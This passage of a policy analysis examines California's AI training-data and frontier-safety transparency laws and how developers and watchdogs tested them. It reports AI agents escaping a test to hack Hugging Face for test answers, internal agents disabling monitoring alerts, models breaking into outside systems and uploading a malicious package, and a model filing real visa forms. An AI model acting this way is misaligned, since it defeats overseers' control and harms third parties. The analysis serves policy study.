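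AB 2013 has a different purpose, and its single web page was supposed to serve several groups of readers. Its author, Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to compare AI systems and decide how far to trust them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know about the data behind software that might be used to judge them. The committee also hoped the bill would reduce bias and "hallucinations", the false statements that AI systems make up, and provide information about privacy and copyright.

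Shen and colleagues argue that such laws fail at three points. A "specification gap" exists when the required facts would not achieve the law's aim even if every company reported them honestly. An "enforcement gap" exists when nobody can make companies report or check what they report. An "impact gap" exists when the facts are available and true but change nobody's behavior.

The specification gap is clearest when someone has a specific question, as when a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained its chatbot on a book she published in 2015. To answer her, the developer would have to provide what Shen and colleagues call "membership access", which means answering queries about whether its training data include a particular document. They found no current policy that requires it.

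AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111* in the California Civil Code, instead requires a summary that covers twelve subjects. These are the items most relevant to her:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether the datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- roughly how many data points they contain
- when the developer collected the data and first used them

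A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book learns almost nothing from the copyright item, although it looks the most useful. Copyright begins when an author writes something down, so it covers most of the recent text on the internet. The developer also gives one answer for all its datasets. Even if each of 200 datasets had only a 5 percent chance of containing a protected work, the chance that at least one did would be above 99.99 percent. Every large developer can therefore be expected to answer yes, whether or not it used her novel.

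The sources could help her more. She could search for her title if the developer named a collection of books whose contents are public, but not if it named only "publicly available data". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a technology newsletter article, similarly concludes that an illustrator may get a source and a range of dates to investigate but not a searchable list of works.

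She cannot settle the question by testing the chatbot either. A model may never reproduce a sentence of her novel even if it was trained on it. Liu and others showed in 2025 that a model can also complete, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data, by combining fragments from other texts. The model may also have learned quotations from the book through reviews and fan sites.

Even with membership access, someone would have to decide what counts as a match. A search for her exact sentences would miss a translation or a badly scanned copy, while a looser search might match somebody else's book. Shen and colleagues treat this as an unsolved technical problem, though it seems less serious for a whole novel than for a news item that many websites have rewritten.

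Authors have learned more from suing. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and authors could search a list of the titles the settlement covered. In a case against OpenAI, a court let authors inspect training data. But a lawsuit does not guarantee a full answer. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that when magazine publishers sued Meta, it told them it had used nine issues from a 17-year period, a number the judge thought "rather fanciful".

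### How "a description" became "a high-level summary"

The bill that Irwin introduced in January 2024 would have helped the novelist somewhat more. That version of California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) would have required "a description of each dataset", along with its source or owner. A developer that had used a collection of pirated books would have had to list it separately. The table compares the wording of the introduced bill, the Senate committee's version of June 2024 and the final law.

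| Subject | January 2024 | June 2024 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | A description of each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets | A high-level summary of the datasets |
| Type of data | A clear definition of each category | A clear definition, with sample values | Types of label, or general characteristics |
| Cleaning and processing | Not covered | A description | Whether there was any, and why |
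| Dates of use | First and last | First and last | First |
| Systems covered | AI in general | AI in general | Generative AI |

Amendments doubled the number of required items from six to twelve but made several of them easier to satisfy with a single sentence. A legislator could have supported every amendment believing that the bill was getting stronger.

Opponents included technology trade associations, the state Chamber of Commerce, banks and insurers. Some of their objections were reasonable. The early definition of AI could have covered simple statistical formulas, such as those insurers use, and narrowing the bill to generative AI solved this. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that details of training data could reveal business strategy, and this objection did the most to weaken the summaries. Ervin Cohen & Jessup, a law firm, interprets the change to "high-level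 summary" as accepting that a developer's choice of datasets may itself be a trade secret.

Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* doubts that one collective summary is enough, because a list of sources would not show which company supplied which dataset. The firm also considers it unclear whether a developer could comply by writing that it had trained on a large body of internet text and images, and companies had to publish their first summaries before that question was answered.

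### The first statements

Shen and colleagues compared the statements that three large developers had posted by the time the law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's short statement listed public data, data from partners, information from users and from the people it employs to train models, and synthetic data generated by AI systems. The company also said that it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets" and that users can opt out of having their data used.

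Google published one brief statement for all of its generative AI, including its advertising tools, YouTube and its Gemini models. Google was more direct than OpenAI about legally sensitive material, writing that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". But because it says "may", the statement would also be true if Google had used no such material. Readers also can't tell whether it applies to the chatbot, the advertising tools or both.

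Anthropic's statement was the most detailed and tried to address every item on the list, including how the company acquired and processed its data. Anthropic competes with the other two companies, so its decision to give a fuller answer is some evidence that doing so need not give away trade secrets. Shen and colleagues still judged that none of the three statements was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data, or to prompt developers to change how they train models.

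All three companies complied with AB 2013 at least in form, whereas most employers published nothing under New York City's law on hiring software. The developer of a famous chatbot cannot plausibly claim that AB 2013 does not apply to it, and anyone can check whether it has posted a page. However, this comparison covers only three of the best-known developers. The weakness in AB 2013 is that a company can fill the page with boilerplate.

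### Checking the summaries and acting on them

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. It would most likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation. A company that published no summaries for 40 releases would owe at most $100,000 if a court counted each release as one violation. Courts have sometimes counted every affected customer instead, which could make the total far higher. By comparison, the European Commission could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million.

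Shen and colleagues see no clear path to enforcement in California. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has since asked for money to monitor and enforce the law. Private lawsuits are less promising. A novelist who sued under the Unfair Competition Law would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose, which is much harder than showing that it copied her book. She could win a disclosure order or the return of money, but not a penalty, so a copyright lawsuit would usually be a better use of her money.

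A false summary would be even harder to detect than a false nutrition label. An outsider who has only the finished model cannot count its training examples or find out whether the people in its data consented. The best witnesses may be insiders, such as the workers who labeled the data or the firms that sold it. An agency would need a way to receive their complaints and enough expertise to investigate them.

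Even complete and accurate summaries might change little. Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects to one company's data may find no competitor with a different practice. If courts decide that training on copyrighted books is lawful, proof that a developer used the novelist's book will not by itself entitle her to anything. Summaries may also be a poor guide to bias, because a developer can correct for unbalanced data by giving some examples more weight during training, and a balanced dataset does not guarantee a fair model. Someone worried about bias would learn more from tests of the model's answers.

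Shen and colleagues recommend writing training-data disclosures for journalists, researchers and others who can interpret them. This is more realistic than expecting shoppers to compare datasets. It would also require more detail than California now demands, since experts can learn little from OpenAI's four categories.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In its complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argues that the state is taking its property by making it reveal secrets, that the law compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the wording is too vague to follow.

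In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend enforcement against it while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He provisionally treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than political speech. xAI has meanwhile posted its own summary, with broad categories much like OpenAI's.

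MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports xAI's argument on appeal that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", which the judge had thought insufficient. The company also argues that even a partial list of sources could show competitors which data to collect. California replies that it wants only general, factual descriptions of a product, and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute supports the state in a brief arguing that people need this information both as consumers and as citizens (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

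The appeals court heard the case on November 18, and one judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled as of November 28. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, and xAI must comply in the meantime.

xAI's complaint overlaps with the academic criticism more than its opponents might like. The company contends that California never explained how consumers would use the summaries, which is close to what Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. California's defense also has an awkward side. The more firmly its lawyers insist that a summary can be too general to reveal a secret, the harder it becomes to explain what a novelist or a worker would gain from reading it. A more specific law might be easier to justify by its benefits, but it would give xAI a stronger argument about trade secrets.

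The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes lawyers and campaigners who warn that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI would endanger SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably harm those laws less, and SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets. The people quoted think xAI will probably lose, but they have filed or supported a brief against xAI.

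### The European template

The EU AI Act also requires only a summary, but in July 2025 the European Commission published a standard form for it. A developer must name the large public datasets and web crawlers (programs that collect pages) it used, and state when the crawlers ran. It must also list the top 10 percent of internet domains by volume of material supplied, though small companies may list fewer. The form also covers licensed data, users' data, synthetic data and the steps taken to respect copyright owners' opt-outs.

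The novelist would learn more from this form than from the Californian summaries, though she still could not tell from it whether her own book was used. If the developer had copied a large pirate library, the library's domain might appear on the list, and she could check whether the library held her book. If her publisher had licensed the book, she would learn only that the developer had licensed some text. If the book came from a small website outside the top 10 percent, the form would not list the site.

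A common form also helps intermediaries such as journalists, who can see when one developer has left a section nearly empty. That is much harder when Google writes one page for dozens of products and Anthropic answers item by item. But a form cannot prevent vague answers, so the Commission has to challenge them.

Shen and colleagues credit the European rules with better enforcement but leave open whether the required information is detailed enough to change anything. They wrote before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Compliance will remain hard to measure for some time, because developers don't have to publish anything until August 2027 about models that were on the market before August 2025.

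## AI safety frameworks and model reports

Every developer fills in the same European template, but California's SB 53 lets each large frontier developer write the standard that others will hold it to. The law lists subjects the developer's safety framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which the developer will treat a model's abilities as dangerous, but it doesn't set those thresholds.

A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the revised version, so it can follow the new framework for a month while the public can read only the old one.

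A safety framework consists mostly of promises about future conduct, so outsiders can't test it the way a laboratory can test the fat content stated on a biscuit packet. They can only compare it with what the developer does later, which they usually learn from the developer's own model reports.

### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both worry that a model could help someone make nerve gas. Alder promises to give every new model a named test of 200 chemistry questions, and to hold back any model that scores above 40 percent until outside chemists have examined it. Birch promises "appropriate evaluation" of chemical risks. Both then rush out a model without testing it. Anyone who reads Alder's model report can see that the score is missing. Birch can say that its model had changed so little that no further evaluation was appropriate. To prove otherwise,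 the Attorney General would need experts to testify about what counts as appropriate in a field with few settled standards.

Suppose Alder makes ten such promises, releases six models a year, and has a 5 percent chance of missing each promise at each release. It will miss an average of three a year, and its chance of a year without a miss is about 4.6 percent (0.95 to the 60th power). If the state proves half of the misses and imposes the maximum penalty of $1 million for each, Alder will pay an average of $1.5 million a year. Birch will pay nothing, although it may test its models less.

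A company with revenue above $500 million can easily afford that penalty, but it could lose customers and staff if people learned that it had broken a safety promise. Alder's lawyers can easily avoid this risk by replacing the named test with "appropriate evaluation" at the next revision and explaining that the company needs flexibility. Stricter enforcement would make this more tempting, because it would make precise promises riskier without affecting Birch.

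Model Republic's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how Elon Musk's company xAI applied its safety framework in August 2025, shortly before SB 53 became law. The framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. The article argues that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks on its own. If xAI had promised only "acceptable" honesty, outsiders would have had no threshold to compare with the score.

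A developer can also leave it unclear when a new report is due. According to the same article, users appear to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days while Google pointed to its evaluation of the previous model.

Some pressures encourage AI developers to make precise disclosures. Business customers may want to know what a developer has tested, and a company that takes safety seriously may want to prove it. European rules may help too. OpenAI wrote its current framework partly to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which may be one reason it defines levels of risk.

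### The dispute over OpenAI's promises

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high" under the Preparedness Framework, a safety policy the company had adopted before the law required one. The policy called for safeguards in case a model with that rating deceived people or sabotaged safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

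OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company admitted that its policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model report. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the policy did not look ambiguous to him.

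OpenAI may have described its original intention correctly, but it published the narrower reading in its report on the model's safety. If a company can wait until it has to keep a promise to decide what the promise meant, even a precise promise gives the public little protection.

#### The May framework

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet legal requirements. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework would remain "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's designated framework under SB 53. It names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also describes three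 risk tiers.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI assigned no tier in any category to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and said that the newer document explains how those practices fit specific regulations.

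Like Birch, OpenAI left itself room for a partial defense in the wording of its May framework. The company defines tiers for three of the categories but not for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory, so it had no tier to assign there. It promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". When it launches a model, it promises to publish "details of these assessments", but does not explicitly promise to publish the tier.

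The defense is weaker for loss of control. OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates how severe and how likely such harm would be, and SB 53 requires the model report to summarize catastrophic-risk assessments. If OpenAI assessed this risk for GPT-6 Astra, the report should include a summary of that assessment. If it did not, it seems to have departed from its framework.

The missing tiers also matter more in some categories than in others. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and its description of that level closely resembles Tier 3 for cyberattacks in the May framework, so a reader could guess the missing tier. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so readers had no substitute for the missing loss-of-control tier.

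OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions. This is useful evidence about how the model tends to behave. But a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if, among other things, it *can* reliably evade detection, even by people or programs that monitor its written reasoning. A model that behaves better than its predecessor may still have that ability.

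A company with two safety policies could keep its strictest promises in the voluntary one and its most flexible ones in the one that the state can enforce. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes experts who thought OpenAI's internal policies might have required it to pause development of the models. But by then OpenAI had named the May framework as its official one under SB 53, so it is unclear whether breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would still violate the law.

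#### What the state has done

California appears to have published no finding on either set of allegations. In February the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. It opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The office also said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

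Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The suit overlaps with the Midas Project's complaints because the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. However, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites at its head the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state may have chosen those laws partly because they allow a court to order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 offers the state only a fine.

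The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to see more than the company chose to publish.

### Evidence that only the company can see

A developer can publish every section it promised and still mislead readers through its choice of evidence. Suppose a company has ten measures of how much AI is speeding up its research, evenly spaced from 1.55 to 2.45 times the old pace, with an average of 2.0. If it publishes only the lowest five, readers see an average of 1.75 and cannot tell that anything is wrong, because each published figure is accurate.

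Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also shows how much wording can matter. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

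"Not yet by a factor of 2" would be true whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's own later estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times.

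METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, accepts Anthropic's view that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two therefore disagreed about how close the danger was, which an early warning is supposed to show. The public learned of this disagreement almost three months after the Risk Report.

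#### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

Readers cannot easily judge who was right. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

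That reason has some merit. If AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how Anthropic does it could help other companies move faster and leave everyone less time to prepare. But the same details are trade secrets, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to withhold them even if it didn't care about safety.

One useful protection in the arrangement was METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing and that much of it was open to several interpretations. Publishing it all might therefore not have settled the question.

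METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and judged in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One piece of evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and question framing, and because people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including the company's internal tests and monitoring.

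SB 53 did not require Anthropic to give METR access. A developer must report how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it can comply by reporting that none did. Anthropic exposed itself to criticism that a more secretive company would have avoided. METR published that criticism, which makes its agreement that the risk of catastrophe is low more believable. An evaluator that depends on a company for access still has some reason to be lenient, as the factory auditors in Gujarat did when the factories paid them.

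### Measuring what developers publish

The two companies in these disputes publish a good deal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares a wider group. It gives each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The 2025 edition covered 13 companies, and the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. According to CalMatters, a Californian news site, only three of the 13 regularly published incident reports.

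The drop partly reflects changes in how the index was measured. The researchers added new questions and scored several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI, so a lower average does not necessarily mean that any particular company became more secretive. The index also measures whether a company has published something, so a vague or flattering answer may earn the same point as a candid one.

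The 2025 index appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it describes what companies disclosed when they had more freedom to choose. A low average weakens the argument that the market was already supplying enough information. Determining whether the law has helped would require scoring the same companies on the same questions again.

### Whether SB 53 is strict enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency but argues that it would be a poor model for a federal law. The group's main complaint is that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises. It predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The allegations against OpenAI followed that pattern. A small nonprofit compared the documents, and a magazine reported the nonprofit's findings.

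Whistleblowers could provide a stronger check, because they can see whether a company ran a test it claims to have run. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. But an employee has to recognize a violation before reporting it, which is difficult if the company promised only to do what was "appropriate".

ARI also points out that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could write that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", and could abandon a promise by publishing an updated policy. Leading developers are unlikely to be so blunt, because customers and journalists would notice. They are more likely to weaken their policies gradually, turning a fixed threshold into a guideline in one revision and a matter for expert judgment in the next.

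SB 53 itself does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk that it has discovered, but a company can commit to doing so in its safety framework. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so the state could enforce the promise only if OpenAI violated its own standard.

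Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI. It finds that the law partly aligns with three (security, transparency and cooperation), only vaguely aligns with five, including safety and accountability, and lacks the other two, data stewardship and explainability. It concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" when safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

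That phrase fits a framework better than it fits a model report, in which a large developer must also summarize the results of its assessments. Some of the low ratings were inevitable, because a disclosure law will score badly on a scale that rewards bans and mandatory audits, and California covers training data in a separate statute, AB 2013. The transparency rating is more informative, because the analysis finds that SB 53 requires plenty of disclosure but includes no check that readers understand it.

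#### The case for starting with disclosure

Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers value SB 53 for the evidence it produces, so they could accept a loosely worded framework in its first year if it meant learning how companies manage risks. They count the level of detail in frameworks among the decisions California still has to make, and they want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

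ARI and the Carnegie writers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both call SB 53 a first step. One of ARI's objections, that a federal law could take years to update, applies much less to California, whose legislature can amend SB 53 in any session. But SB 53 will produce good evidence only if companies make promises that others can test. If the state acts only against companies that clearly break their promises, developers will learn to write vague ones. To prevent this, the state would need to require a minimum level of detail from all developers at the same time.

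Likely defenders of SB 53 have become less satisfied with it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to the Hugging Face attack and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Rishi Bommasani, who works on the transparency index and helped lead the state's 2025 report on AI policy, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their funding.

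#### What watchdogs owe to the law

A defender of SB 53 could reply that the public knows about these discrepancies only because companies had to publish their promises. This argument is most convincing for the Midas Project's September allegations. OpenAI wrote the May framework to meet legal requirements, and the Midas Project could compare it with the model reports without the company's help.

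The reply is weaker for the other cases. Before SB 53 became law, xAI published both its honesty threshold and the score that exceeded it. OpenAI had adopted the Preparedness Framework voluntarily. METR learned of Anthropic's private estimate because Anthropic chose to share it.

SB 53 mattered in the February dispute mainly because it made breaking a promise a possible violation of the law. OpenAI had to say publicly that it had complied, when it might otherwise have said only that its policy had changed. The state still appears not to have said whether it agrees.

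Required publication also makes some failures much easier to find than others. Any reader can notice that a model report lacks a section on loss of control, but it took METR's specialists, with access to Anthropic's internal data, to show that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.97 on one leading measure. The Midas Project would have had nothing to report about a developer that included every promised section and filled it with carefully chosen evidence.

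## Reports of dangerous AI incidents

A developer can choose which evidence goes into a model report, but it has less control over the evidence of an accident, because outsiders may have seen the accident or been harmed by it. SB 53 therefore also requires frontier developers to report certain events to the state. This works only if the developer notices the event, recognizes that it meets the legal definition, and reports it in time. An official must then read the report and be able to act on it.

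### What California counts as an incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature defined as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
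- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the deception clause covers warning signs that appear before any harm. The others apply only after someone has been hurt or, for a catastrophic risk, after a single event has caused more than $1 billion in property damage. If spies stole the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to injury or a catastrophe. Oddly, the Act's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that damages only property.

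Under the final Act, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the 15 days as running from the incident itself. Because they run from discovery instead, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time, and one that never notices an incident does not have to report it.

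The report can be very short. It must give the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review developers' reports.

Legislators exempted these reports from records requests because they thought publicity could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Companies may also report more honestly in confidence, since people who might sue would have less evidence to use against them. But confidentiality leaves the public with only the office's anonymized yearly summary, first due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If developers have reported only one or two incidents, officials will find it hard to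 describe them without identifying the company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to California's court filing, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, apparently meaning its own customers' data.

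OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, had earlier published OpenAI's description of its incident response plans. The plans included special protocols for AI safety incidents and staff on call, but they could not help until someone reported a problem.

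Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the attack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The lack of reports before July was therefore poor evidence that models were staying inside their test environments.

#### Why the state did not require a report

California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the research group GovAI. Most of the state's definition of a reportable incident did not apply because nobody reported a death, an injury or damage approaching $1 billion.

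The deception clause is harder to rule out. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents broke out without deceiving anyone, or that stealing test answers does not show a greater risk of mass casualties. People seem to read the law differently even within the state government. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the Assembly committee that handles AI bills, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had to be reported, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

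A later discovery may fit the deception clause better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively in the course of ordinary work, and the danger was great enough, OpenAI had to tell the state within 15 days. The public cannot check whether it did, because the reports are confidential.

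#### How the public found out

OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21 and published a longer report on August 26. It also notified the European Union's authorities, though GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation. According to GovAI, the public learned of this year's incidents from outside researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies their agents had broken into, rather than from mandatory reports.

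OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face already knew about it. A company shows more candor when it reveals an incident that no outsider has noticed.

### What Anthropic chose to disclose

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

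That last finding also matters legally, because SB 53 covers an incident that hurts nobody only if it involved deception. But Anthropic made the judgment about its own models, from records it holds.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a stranger case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, though SB 53 would not have required a report because the applications hurt nobody. The episode was still a useful warning, because a model had again taken real-world actions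 during an exercise.

Anthropic deserves credit for these disclosures, but they do not show how many other incidents the company found. According to Xinhua's report on the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public.

Companies currently decide what, when and how to report after such breakouts (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Anthropic disclosed four break-ins and OpenAI disclosed 27 losses of control, but these figures don't show that Anthropic is safer. The companies may be counting different things, and the one that looks harder for incidents will find more.

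### Where other laws stop

Several older laws require companies to report some kinds of accident. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company may still have no clear duty to disclose an AI system's alarming behavior in a test if that behavior has not harmed investors, consumers or anyone's private data.

The SEC requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. The rule did not apply to OpenAI or Hugging Face in July because neither was a public company. Anthropic has had to follow it since going public in November, but a serious incident can be financially trivial for a very large company. If a company worth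 $500 billion spends $50 million repairing damage caused by its AI agents, the expense equals 0.01 percent of its value.

All 50 states have laws that require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, such as financial details. These laws are meant to protect the people whose information is exposed, so whether they apply depends on what the intruder saw, not on how the intruder got in. An AI agent that broke through a company's defenses and took only the answers to a test would probably not trigger them.

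The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company for deceiving consumers, for example by concealing known security weaknesses or exaggerating its safeguards. This power can apply to conduct that the reporting rules don't cover. But the commission has to learn of the deception first, and deception is harder to prove when a company has made no claims about its safety.

### How wide the definition should be

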